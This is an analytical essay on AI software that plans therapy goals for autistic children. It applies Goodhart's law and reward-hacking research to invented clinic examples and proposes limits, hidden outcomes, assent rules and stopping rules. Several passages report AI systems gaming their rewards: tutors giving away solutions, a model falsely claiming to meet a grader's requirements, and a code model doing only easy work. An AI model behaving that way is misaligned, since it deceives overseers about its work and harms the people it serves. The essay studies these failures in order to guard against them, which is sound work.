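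The system doesn't take in the person's own account of their stuttering. In the tested version, even the patient information that a clinician typed in never reached the language model. The system rates its confidence in what it detected in the recording as high, medium or low, but produces a plan in every case. A safer version would ask for another recording when confidence is low, and would ask the person what they want from therapy before writing anything.

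### What is in use and what is still research

None of these studies shows a system choosing goals for children in an ordinary clinic. Kohli's recommendations, Forta's model for treatment hours and ASDAgent were all tested on existing records. Kiwi adjusted its teaching in family homes, but only for maths games as part of a study. The Virtual Speech Therapist is on a public website, although its developers intend clinicians to supervise its use and have not tested whether its plans help anyone. Forta's recording app was in routine use with families, so one provider already has the data an optimising system would need.

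The robots are the only optimisers among these systems, and they learned from narrow rewards with little data. The other systems mostly imitate clinicians. This includes the speech therapy system, which is designed to produce a plan that a clinician would approve, though it uses written guidance rather than past plans. If its developers began training it on how often clinicians approve its drafts, it would become an optimiser too, with approval as its reward.

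| System | What it does | Reward or score | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar children, Kohli and colleagues | Imitates | Match with therapists' plans, share of recommended targets mastered | Wellbeing, and whether the goals were worth having |
| Collaborative filtering, Kohli and colleagues | Mostly imitates, but uses days to mastery | The same | Wellbeing, and what the children liked |
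| Treatment hours, Maharjan and colleagues | Imitates | Match with authorised hours | Benefit and burden of the hours |
| Kiwi, Clabaugh and colleagues | Optimises | Difficulty without too many mistakes, little help | Whether the adaptation itself helped |
| Memory game, Stolarz and colleagues | Optimises, using predictions | Game score, estimated engagement | Any effect on autistic children |
| ASDAgent, Lai and colleagues | Imitates | Match with therapists' strategies | How a child responds to it |
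| Virtual Speech Therapist, Sheikh and colleagues | Drafts plans from clinical guidance | One therapist's opinion | Clients' own goals, and any result of therapy |

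## How optimising for recorded goals can move away from wellbeing

Suppose Ines's clinic finds in its old records that children who master more targets are usually doing better at home and at nursery. The number of targets mastered is then worth watching, and a manager who sees a child's count drop should ask what is wrong. But staff chose those children's programmes for many reasons, and raising the count was only one of them. If software instead picks whichever programme has the highest count, it will pick unusual programmes, and the old pattern may not hold for those.

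### Picking the best of 100 programmes

Some shortfall between a programme's score and its true benefit is unavoidable even when everybody is honest. Suppose the software can choose among 100 programmes for Ines, whose true benefits to her follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. It has only a score for each programme, equal to the true benefit plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the highest score is about 3.5 points, but the true benefit of the programme with that score is only about 1.8 points.

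This happens because a very high score usually takes both a good programme and a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If V is the benefit, E the error and M = V + E the score, then for normally distributed V and E:

average V at score m = mean(V) + (m − mean(V) − mean(E)) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

When the error and the benefit have equal variances, the fraction is one half. If the error had four times the variance of the benefit, the fraction would be one fifth, and the winning programme would score 5.6 points and deliver 1.1 points of benefit.

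A vendor who promised Ines's parents 3.5 points would have overstated the benefit, but she is still 1.8 points better off. Choosing by true benefit would have gained her only 2.5. Searching more widely also helps, since the top-scoring of ten programmes would have been worth about 1.1. Gao and colleagues point out that with noise of this kind, the true value always rises with the score, so there must be another cause when a higher score leaves a child worse off.

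### Rare, large errors

When a few scoring errors are very large, comparing more programmes can lead the clinic to choose a worse one for Ines. Suppose 1% of programmes score 10 points too high because of a fault, such as an app that counts every tap on a picture as a new request. The chance that at least one programme has the fault is 10% among ten programmes and 63% among 100. A faulty programme almost always wins, and if it is the only faulty one, its benefit is no better on average than that of a programme picked at random. When the clinic compares 100 programmes instead of ten, the winner's score is much higher, but its average benefit falls from about 1.0 points to 0.8.

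A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of pushing a measure very high depends on how heavy-tailed the measure's error is. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

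Their proof assumed that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. If value and error are both normally distributed and the value varies more than the error, choosing higher scores keeps raising the value, but the correlation between score and value approaches zero among the highest scores. A clinic that compared only its best-scoring programmes might conclude that the score was worthless when it was still a useful guide.

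Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to come with low value. The average value among scores above a required score m then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. With b = 3, doubling m cuts the average value to a quarter, and as m keeps rising, the average approaches its minimum. They built the link between error and value into the example, so it proves that such a collapse is possible but not that it is common. The link is at least plausible in a clinic, where, for instance, unrecorded help inflates the score most for the child who has learned least.

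When scores and benefits are normally distributed, picking higher scores can reduce the benefit only if the two were already negatively correlated. A clinic that measured both would notice that. Rare errors are more dangerous because the old records may not contain any.

### Four types of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures by what breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. The examples about Ines are invented.

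| Type | What breaks the relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The programme with the best score was partly lucky |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur only in unusual conditions | Five new targets a month went with real progress, but a child can reach 60 a month only if they are trivial |
| Causal | Somebody changes the score, or something connected to it, in a way that doesn't serve the goal | The technician leaves the break card in Ines's hand, so she "asks" in every trial |
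| Adversarial | Other people respond to the measure with aims of their own | A clinic that is paid per mastered target splits each target in two |

Regressional failure is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest type to handle, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy the score is can discount the score accordingly. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since behaviour may change sharply as a system gets better at raising the score. A successful pilot with a weak version of the software is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger version will behave.

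Some causal failures are worse than others. Manheim and Garrabrant compare a teacher who trains pupils in taking tests with one who alters the grades. The training may make test scores less informative without leaving anyone worse off, whereas altering grades contributes nothing to learning. Their example of the adversarial type is the possibly legendary story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

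### Thirty hours of teaching

Optimising recorded goals can cause serious harm even without noise or cheating. In this invented example, every record is accurate and every child learns what the record shows. A clinic has 30 hours to teach one child and can choose from 28 targets.

| Kind of target | Number available | Hours for each | Wellbeing from each | Wellbeing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
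| Valuable, such as telling an adult that something hurts | 3 | 10 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Harmful, such as keeping her hands still when she is upset | 5 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Minor, such as naming another colour | 20 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

To maximise wellbeing, the clinic should spend all 30 hours on the three valuable targets. Software that maximises the count would instead start with the targets that take the least time. The next table shows the change from the first plan to the second, with one valuable target replaced at a time.

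| Plan | Targets mastered | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 valuable | 3 | +9 |
| 2 valuable, 10 minor | 12 | +7 |
| 1 valuable, 20 minor | 21 | +5 |
| 20 minor, 5 harmful | 25 | −3 |

The first two replacements each add nine targets and lower wellbeing by 2 points. The last adds only four targets and lowers wellbeing by 8 points, which is most of the total loss. If the clinic bars the harmful targets but still maximises the count, the software stops at 21 targets and a wellbeing score of +5. The child is much better off than at −3 but still 4 points short of the best plan, because the minor targets take the time needed for two valuable ones.

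The old records might not have shown this problem. Teaching all 28 targets would take 60 hours and raise wellbeing by 6 points. If staff chose at random among the plans that exactly fill 30 hours, they would teach half of each kind of target on average, so a child would master an average of 14 targets and gain 3 points. Children who received more hours with the same mix of targets would master more of them and gain more points. Across the caseload, the number of targets mastered would rise with wellbeing and look like an excellent proxy for it.

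Teaching also competes with things that aren't targets, such as naps and free play. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about rewards that leave out some of what matters. Optimising such a reward can push the true value arbitrarily low if each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last, and if each further gain in one thing takes away more of the others. A child's week is quite like this. Her 40th hour of teaching probably adds less than her tenth, and it may take the last hour she had for playing. Software that could also set her weekly hours would get no reward for leaving her that hour.

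### What counts as reward hacking

Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Skalse and colleagues turned this into a formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected reward under the proxy and J₂ the expected true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

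A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The count of targets is hackable in the 30-hour example because it ranks the plan worth −3 above the plan worth +9.

Very few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a proxy is safe only in trivial cases, such as when it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. With a limited list of policies, some useful proxy always passes. Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, and the same reasoning applies to targets. Suppose three targets are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. Counting the targets met is a safe proxy, because any two are worth more than any one. If the most valuable target were worth 3 points, counting would favour meeting the other two instead, although together they are worth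 only 2.5.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is far too strict, because nearly every proxy people use fails it. The paper instead considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and counts the result as hacking only if the true reward falls below some threshold. In the 30-hour example, a natural threshold is the +3 that staff achieved by choosing at random. Maximising the count without restrictions gives −3, which is hacking. Maximising it with the harmful targets barred gives +5, which is not hacking, even though the child could have had +9.

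The looser definition is more useful to a buyer, who needs to know whether software will do better than current practice. The stricter one is useful to a designer, who can use it to look for pairs of plans that the software would rank in the wrong order, before any child has used the system.

### What happens as optimisation gets stronger

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment on this in 2022, with language models that are now very old. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised against the smaller ones in two ways. The first was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model changes its behaviour to earn more reward.

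With both methods the score from the large model first rose and then fell, while the score that the system was optimising kept rising. For the method that picks the best of many answers, the true score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the quality of the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Proxies trained on more data did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. That number may not apply in other settings, but a clinic with 30 families should be wary of a reward that software has learned from their ratings.

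Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they could check against the large model's scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that in practice nobody can tell in advance where optimisation turns harmful, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. A clinic would have the same difficulty locating the peak, though the paper's conclusion about losing control of such systems goes well beyond anything a therapy scheduler could do. In the 30-hour example, staff who didn't measure wellbeing would see only the counts of 3, 12, 21 and 25, which give no sign of a turning point.

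Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a similar result for very capable systems whose fixed objective is slightly wrong. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and highly competent behaviour leads to catastrophe, but limiting a system's abilities to the right degree produces valuable results. The 30-hour example is a small version of this, since choosing plans at random gives +3 and choosing the plan with the highest count gives −3.

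### How drift could happen in developmental services

The documented AI cases below come from tutoring, programming and question answering, and none involves a therapy record. The absence of therapy cases is only weak evidence that therapy software is safe, because the systems that select goals have not yet been able to change a child's programme.

| Route | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI |
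|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy targets | Documented in university admissions | Documented in programming |
| Giving too much help | Documented in tutoring, though not because of a measure | Documented with simulated pupils |
| Suppressing a sign of distress | Critics and former clients describe it | Only inferred |
| Rewarding compliance | Former clients describe it | Only inferred |
| Recording what the system expects | Documented among researchers | Only inferred for staff who use software |

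**Easy targets.** A system that counts mastered targets has a reason to choose easy ones, such as teaching a person colour names before teaching them to say "something hurts". Organisations already game measures in this way without AI. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. The closest AI parallel is in *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write faster programs for graphics chips. On one set of tasks, the model was supposed to combine several operations into one, but it combined only the simple operations and left the slow ones, which were the ones worth speeding up, unchanged.

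The evidence from education is weaker. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, simulated a tutor that could either teach, for a reward of 0.6, or engage the pupil without teaching anything, for a reward of 1. After training, the tutor chose not to teach about 93% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had given that action the higher reward. They also report that 26.5% of interactions on one real learning platform, and 3.1% on another, showed engagement without a gain in mastery. Those figures could include pupils practising something they already know, and they don't show that an optimiser caused any of these interactions.

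**Too much help** is the best-documented way an AI optimising for recorded goals can move away from a person's wellbeing. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor a simulated pupil in maths. The reward depended on whether the pupil, who could still see the conversation, could solve the problem afterwards. The researchers could also subtract a penalty when other models judged the teaching bad, for example because the tutor gave the solution away.

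| Tutor | Rise in problems solved | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Someone who judged tutors only by the number of problems solved would choose one that gives away the answers. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports that a tutor for medical students also learned to reveal the correct diagnosis early when the reward stressed whether the group reached it.

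Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, found that a better test did not by itself stop an AI tutor from giving away answers. They tested the simulated pupil on a new problem and hid everything the tutor had said, so that giving away the answer no longer raised the reward. The tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. When the researchers also cancelled the reward for any conversation with a giveaway or a false statement, the figure fell to 31%, and the pupil's measured gain was almost the same (0.25 compared with 0.23). The new test alone no longer rewarded giveaways but did not penalise them, and Macina and colleagues argue that training does not remove a behaviour that goes unpenalised. They ran each version only once, with a small model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

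Another of their results is more worrying for therapy. In the full version of the training, the tutor stopped asking the pupil to work independently. Independent work helps over several problems, but the reward covered only one. Ines's technician has to fade prompts, which means fewer correct responses this week but helps next month. Software scored on each session separately would do better by keeping the prompts. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting a similar pattern in health apps, where frequent nudges can make people more active at first but less active later, or lead them to drop out.

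Mastery criteria in ABA give some protection, but not against unrecorded help. People also help too much even when they aren't rewarded for it. According to Macina and colleagues, human tutors in one collection of conversations gave answers or solved the problem jointly with the pupil in about 29% of their moves.

**Signs of distress.** If a record counts table-sweeping or crying, staff can lower the count by finding out what upsets Ines or by training her not to show it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple score gives the same value to behaviours that differ in ways people care about, and that an optimiser tends towards whichever is easiest to produce. A calm child and a child who hides her distress would have identical entries. It may take weeks to find out that the lights at nursery hurt Ines's eyes, while rewarding "quiet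 sitting" could improve the graph within days.

"Quiet hands" shows that human teams have taught children to suppress such signs, though nobody has measured how much of this was due to pressure to improve the recorded figures. The nearest AI example is again in *ClinTutor-R1*, where the tutor sometimes softened or avoided a correction when a medical student proposed something dangerous. The conversation stayed pleasant, but the student's mistake was not properly corrected.

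A child's refusals reduce the number of trials recorded. If a technician runs two trials a minute, a five-minute pause after a refusal means ten fewer trials. Software rewarded for correct trials would learn to prevent refusals. It might do this by choosing activities Ines likes, which would be good for her. But if it can also control when she gets her favourite toy or a break, it might withhold these until she cooperates. Both methods increase the number of correct trials, so the software would be rewarded for either. Former clients' accounts suggest that people have taught compliance by withholding things in this way, but the claim that software might do the same is an inference from how the reward works.

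Suppose the tablet shows "likely to master today" just before a session, and Ines then half-reaches for the card. The technician has to decide whether that counts, and the prediction may influence the decision. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* explains that people tend to notice and recall what confirms their beliefs. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* cites several psychological studies in which two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis.

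The effect on a score may be small. If a technician makes six errors in 100 trials, four in the expected direction and two against it, the score is off by only two points. *Accuracy of paper-and-pencil systematic observation versus computer-aided systems* found that people with formal training can record behaviour very accurately, though it compared recording methods and did not test the effect of expectations. But two points are enough to turn 78% into 80%, and the target then counts as mastered. Such errors can also lead to more errors. Maier and colleagues note that a system can change the data it learns from. If technicians round up when the tablet predicts success, the predictions will look more accurate, and staff will have more reason to trust them.

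An AI system that writes its own session notes could mislead its graders more directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that answered science questions while another model graded the answers against a list of requirements. During training, the first model increasingly claimed that its answers met the requirements instead of meeting them. At one point in training, 75% of its answers contained such claims. When the researchers told the grader to give no credit for mere claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model, prepared differently before the same kind of training, hardly ever made such claims, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The habit isn't inevitable, but the original scores did little to show which model had it.

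### Why the gap may stay small

Most therapy software is a weak optimiser. A program that chooses between three ways of prompting Ines to use one card has few opportunities to do harm, and it learns from a few hundred trials at most. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, mild optimisation improved the true score, which declined only with further optimisation. In the 30-hour example, software that maximises the count after somebody has barred the harmful targets scores 5 points, compared with 3 for choosing at random. Analysts don't choose at random, so this doesn't show that the software would do better than them.

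A weaker model isn't always safer, however. *Kevin* reports that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model, because shortcuts are then the only way it can earn any reward. A small model in that project often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. The researchers switched to a more capable model to prevent this, but that model then combined only the simple operations. A therapy system is safest when it has few ways to raise its score and teaches well. If it can't teach Ines to say that something hurts, it will earn all of its reward from colour names.

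Clinicians can also catch bad suggestions, as the speech therapist did with several of the plans for people who stutter. In the 30-hour example, an analyst who rejects the five harmful targets improves the result from −3 to +5. But the analyst would have no reason to reject any of the remaining targets, because naming a colour is a reasonable thing to teach. The other 4 points are lost because the plan includes these targets instead of better ones, and an analyst who approves targets one at a time doesn't compare them.

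Maximising the count does less damage when the goals are good in themselves, as many are. Suppose each minor target were worth 0.3 points, so that an hour spent on one did as much good as an hour spent on a valuable target. With the harmful targets barred, the software would still choose one valuable target and 20 minor ones, and wellbeing would be 3 + 20 × 0.3 = 9, the same as under the best plan. How much a clinic loses by counting targets therefore depends mainly on how much their value per hour varies, which nobody seems to have measured. In the survey by Baiden and colleagues, autistic adults' support for common goals varied widely, so all targets are unlikely to be worth about the same, although support for a goal doesn't measure its value per hour.

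## Setting limits, watching for drift and stopping the system

Suppose Ines's clinic buys software that plans her sessions and is rewarded for the number of mastered targets. Staff can't predict how much harm this reward might do, but they can limit what the software may change, check its results against records it can't affect, and agree in advance when to switch it off.

### Deciding what the software may change

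The clinic should first restrict the software to goals that have passed the screen. In the 30-hour example, barring the harmful targets raised the child's wellbeing from −3 to +5, which is two-thirds of the possible improvement. However, screening takes time, and a short list of approved goals may leave out something the child needs.

Next, the clinic has to decide which choices the software may make alone. AIC-ABA's *Artificial Intelligence and Behavior Analysis* (2025), a set of guidelines from a volunteer group called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium for ABA, separates high-stakes uses of AI, which can have serious and often irreversible effects, from low-stakes uses, whose effects are minor or reversible. Treatment recommendations count as high-stakes. A clinic needs a finer division than this, because picking a photograph of a shoe and dropping a goal are both treatment decisions.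 For Ines it might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which approved target comes next, which pictures to use, how long to wait before a prompt | The software, within a range the analyst sets |
| Adding or dropping a target, changing the weekly hours | The software proposes and the analyst decides |
| Mastery criteria, what counts as a refusal, access to breaks and favourite toys | Staff only |

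Mastery criteria belong in the last row because they define the reward. If the software could loosen them, it could raise its score without teaching Ines anything. Breaks and toys are in the same row so that the software can't use them to make her comply.

This arrangement takes up the analyst's time. With 15 children and ten proposals a month for each, she has 150 decisions to make every month, which take five hours at two minutes each. If she doesn't have five hours, she will start approving proposals without reading them. *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis*, guidance from the Council of Autism Service Providers, suggests that clinics begin with low-risk uses and move gradually to more complex ones. This would let the clinic find out how much review its staff can do properly.

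### Capping departures from clinicians' practice

A programme of approved targets can still be poor, so the clinic should also limit how far the software may depart from what clinicians usually do. In the 30-hour example, staff who chose at random spent about ten hours on minor targets. If the clinic barred the harmful targets and limited the minor ones to ten hours, the software would choose ten minor targets and two valuable ones. The number of targets would fall from 21 to 12, and wellbeing would rise from +5 to +7.

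A cap also keeps the software in territory where past records are informative. Nam and colleagues developed a way to predict the long-term results of a new policy from its first few weeks. They take old records that contain both the early weeks and the final result, fit a model that predicts the result from the early weeks, and apply it to people under the new policy. Old cases can get more weight if they resemble what happens under the new policy:

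w = how common a situation is under the new policy / how common it was in the old records

The possible error grows with the largest value of w. Suppose 2% of past programmes consisted almost entirely of minor targets, and the software gives such programmes to 60% of children. Then w is 30, and the clinic is relying heavily on a few old cases. A cap of w = 3 would limit these programmes to 6% of children. If such programmes had never occurred before, the records could not support any prediction about them.

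In simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging, the method predicted long-term results more accurately than earlier methods, and it was better at quickly spotting policies that would do much worse than past ones. A clinic could use it as an early warning, but the clinic would need to know how children in its earlier programmes fared years later, and few do.

A cap preserves clinicians' mistakes along with their good habits. The best plan in the 30-hour example used all the time for valuable targets, about twice the time staff usually gave them, so a strict cap on every kind of change would have ruled it out. The clinic could raise the cap gradually as test results come in, and let the analyst exceed it at any time if she writes down why.

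### One weighted reward or separate limits

The clinic must also decide how the software should treat results that conflict. *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies conflicts between early and late results. For instance, clickbait brings a video site more clicks at first but may later drive users away. Job training can lower people's income for a while before raising it.

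Let S(π) be the average short-term result under a policy π, and L(π) the average long-term result. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to balance them:

- **A floor:** make L(π) as large as possible while keeping S(π) at or above a set minimum, or the reverse.
- **A weighted sum:** make S(π) + λL(π) as large as possible, where λ is the weight on the long-term result.

The weighted sum implies that the software should make a change for a child if s + λl is at least zero, where s and l are its estimates of how much the change would affect her short-term and long-term results.

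Suppose fading Ines's prompts would lower her short-term result by 1 point and raise her long-term result by 3. With λ = 0.5, the sum is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so the software fades the prompts. With λ = 0.2, the sum is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so it keeps them. Few parents or analysts could tell from λ = 0.2 that Ines would never learn to ask on her own.

Wu and colleagues treat the floor and the weighted sum as two forms of one problem, because moving the floor has much the same effect as changing the weight. The difference is important in a clinic, though, because a weighted sum lets enough of one thing offset any amount of another. If the reward were one point per target minus two points per hour of distress, a programme that brought ten targets and four hours of distress would score +2, and the software would rank it above no programme. A limit of half an hour of distress a week would rule it out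 however many targets it brought. Parents can also understand a limit like that and object to it.

Limits have a weakness too, because the software gains nothing by reducing distress below the limit and may allow as much as the limit permits. The floor that Wu and colleagues describe also applies to the average over everyone. Among 20 children, one could have five hours of distress a week and the other 19 a quarter of an hour each, and the average would still be under half an hour. A clinic should therefore set limits for each child. I would use weights for things that people are willing to trade, such as one useful skill against another, and limits for distress, weekly hours and safety.

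Long-term results are often missing because families tend to leave when the early results are poor. Wu and colleagues estimate the missing results from people with the same characteristics, treatment and early results whose long-term results are known. This works only if nothing else connects leaving with how people fare later. Suppose Ines's family leaves because she cries every morning before the session, and the clinic has recorded only her targets. The method would assume she did as well as children with similar targets who stayed. Staff should record why families leave and ask to test their children too.

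### When a child withdraws assent

Assent is a person's own agreement to take part, expressed in words or behaviour, when someone else gives legal consent. Ines's parents have consented to the programme, but she can withdraw her assent in any session. Staff should treat a refusal as a reason to stop, and the software should have no way to train her out of refusing.

Allen, Mellon and colleagues (2024), in *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, advise staff to write down how each client shows and withdraws assent, since the signs vary between people and activities. Approaching the room, the adult or the materials may show assent. Saying "no", trying to leave or having to be forced into the room shows that the client does not assent. Staff should also agree beforehand when a refusal ends the session, and record refusals so that they can change the goal, the timing or the adult.

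People who don't speak can take part in this. *Before the Potty Party*, an article on toilet training, gives the example of a child who sticks a happy or sad face on a picture chart in the bathroom. In *Play-Based Naturalistic Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Intervention*, a study of communication aids, the researchers began with a question such as "Want to come and play?", watched how each child responded, and would have stopped or cancelled the session if the child had shown dissent. *Feasibility study of a randomised controlled trial* describes a planned trial of a humanoid robot with autistic children. Sessions would pause or stop if a child became distressed, and a parent watching through a one-way mirror could come in to comfort the child.

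The people in the next table are invented.

| Person | Signs of assent | Signs of withdrawal | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, three, who speaks a few words | Sits down by herself, reaches for the puzzle | Pushes the puzzle away, turns her back | Remove the puzzle, wait, offer it once more and then stop |
| A boy of nine who uses a communication device | Presses "more" | Presses "finished", or puts the device down and walks off | End the activity at once, so that "finished" keeps its meaning |
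| A man of 30 with profound disabilities | Turns towards the voice, relaxes his hands | Stiffens, shuts his eyes | Stop and check for pain or tiredness |

These signs are easy to misread. Suppose Ines wants to stop in five out of every 100 ten-minute periods. Staff notice four of the five, but they also wrongly think she wants to stop in a tenth of the other 95. They would stop 13 or 14 times, and she would have wanted only four of those stops. The clinic should accept many mistaken stops rather than tell staff to be stricter about when to stop, because a mistaken stop loses a few minutes of teaching, whereas a missed refusal keeps a child in something she is trying to get away from.

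A child who never refuses is also hard to interpret. In the study of communication aids, no child showed dissent in any session. The children may have liked the play, but a child who learns that refusing doesn't work will also stop refusing. The technician can check by occasionally offering Ines something harmless that she is known to dislike, such as a boring toy. If she accepts that too, staff can learn very little from her apparent assent to the teaching.

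In *Evaluation of Assent Withdrawal Training for Board Certified Behavior Analysts* (2026), all the analysts who took part learned to recognise withdrawn assent and change their teaching in response, and they kept these skills. The training used written definitions, regular checks and flowcharts. The results show that analysts can apply a definition of withdrawn assent, but not that the definition matches what the child wants. Allen and colleagues cite a review which found that only 28 of 187 behaviour-analytic studies with assent procedures described them in detail.

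The usual objection is that children will lose teaching time. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* accepts this concern as valid and suggests changing the materials or the order and timing of tasks to make the child more willing. It allows exceptions for safety and for long-term quality of life. ASAT's *What Is Assent in ABA Intervention* also makes exceptions for danger and for society's rules and laws. The exception for quality of life worries me more than the one for safety, because a clinician could use it to defend almost any goal. Ines's parents and analyst should write a short list of exceptions before teaching starts, such as stopping at the kerb and taking medicine, and the software should never be able to add to it.

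The software also needs a sensible way to count refusals. If it marks them as incorrect, Ines's score falls when she refuses, so the software can raise her score by preventing refusals. If it leaves them out, she can score 100% by getting six easy trials right and refusing the four hard ones. The clinic can fix this by requiring at least ten completed trials before a session counts towards mastery.

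When Ines stops a session early, the clinic could give the software the reward it would probably have earned if she had carried on. If she usually gets eight in ten trials right and stops ten trials early, the software gets credit for eight correct answers. It then gains nothing by keeping her in the session. The clinic must keep this credit out of her record and its bill. Because the credit also removes any incentive to make sessions pleasant, a person should review her refusals every week.

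### Keeping some results away from the optimiser

A hidden outcome is one that the software never receives as a reward or as data, and that nobody uses to tune it. For Ines, this could be how often she uses the break card at nursery, or her signs of happiness in videos that someone outside the clinic picks at random. If her mastered targets rise while these outcomes get worse, the clinic has evidence of drift that the software could not have masked.

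The software could plan better lessons if the clinic didn't hide data on which skills Ines uses at nursery. The clinic could give the software the nursery results for a random half of her targets and send the rest only to an outside assessor. Improvements that appear in both halves are more likely to be real.

Managers can spoil a hidden outcome without meaning to. Suppose the clinic tries 20 settings of the software, none better than the old programme, and each has a 5% chance of looking better on the hidden outcome by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the managers keep a setting because it looks better, they have optimised the hidden outcome themselves. They need fresh data on that setting before they believe the result.

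The clinic should also test retention and generalisation on a fixed schedule. One month after Ines masters a target, with no drills in between, an adult who hasn't taught it could check whether she uses it somewhere nobody has taught it. Staff should book the test on the day she masters the target. In the study of communication aids, the researchers planned to check whether the effects lasted, but the school year ended before they could.

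### A rise in mastery that leaves fewer skills

Suppose these tests give the following results for one child.

| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets mastered per month | 6 | 10 |
| Share still used in a new setting a month later | 70% | 40% |
| Skills kept per month | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Targets mastered but not kept | 1.8 | 6.0 |

A report to the payer would show a 67% rise in mastered targets, but the child keeps slightly fewer skills than before. She also now works through six targets a month that she doesn't go on to use. At ten targets a month, she would have to keep at least 42% of them to match the old result.

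A clinic could not reliably detect the fall from 4.2 to 4.0 skills by counting them. Even if the number of mastered targets never varied, the clinic would need about 720 child-months of data (60 children for a year) both before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fall in the share from 70% to 40% is much easier to detect, so the stopping rule should use the share.

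| Targets tested | Pause if she still uses | Chance of a false alarm if the share is still 70% | Chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or fewer | 4.7% | 63% |
| 20 | 9 or fewer | 1.7% | 76% |
| 40 | 21 or fewer | 1.5% | 96% |

With ten new targets a month, a clinic that checks one child every month under the first rule has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it waits for 20 targets and checks every two months, the chance falls to 10%. The clinic is then slower to notice a real problem, but it has a 94% chance of catching the fall by the second check, two months after the first. Waiting for 40 targets from one child would take four months, which seems too long.

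A written rule for this clinic could be:

1. **Pause for one child** if she still uses nine or fewer of the last 20 targets tested. She goes back to the analyst's own plan until the analyst has found the reason.
2. **Pause for everyone** if children still use 42 or fewer of 80 targets tested in a month, ten from each of eight children.
3. **Stop after six months** unless the number of skills kept per child is clearly higher than before the software.
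4. **Stop the same day** if the software's choices may have led to an injury, new self-injury or severe distress.

False alarms are unavoidable with few children. In a clinic with 20 children, the rule for a single child would pause the software for about two of them each year even if nothing had changed. This is tolerable because a paused child only spends a few weeks on the analyst's plan. The estimate of 70% is also uncertain. Three months at six targets a month give only 18 tests, and if the child kept 13 of those skills, the true share she keeps could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. The clinic can get a steadier starting figure by combining results from several children.

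Pooling targets across children adds less information than the number of targets suggests, because results from the same child tend to be similar. If the correlation between two targets from the same child is 0.1, ten targets from each child carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about five, independent targets. The 80 targets in the second rule therefore carry as much information as about 42 independent ones, which is why its threshold is close to the one for 40. A child who is doing badly can also go unnoticed in an average, so the clinic needs the rule for individual children as well.

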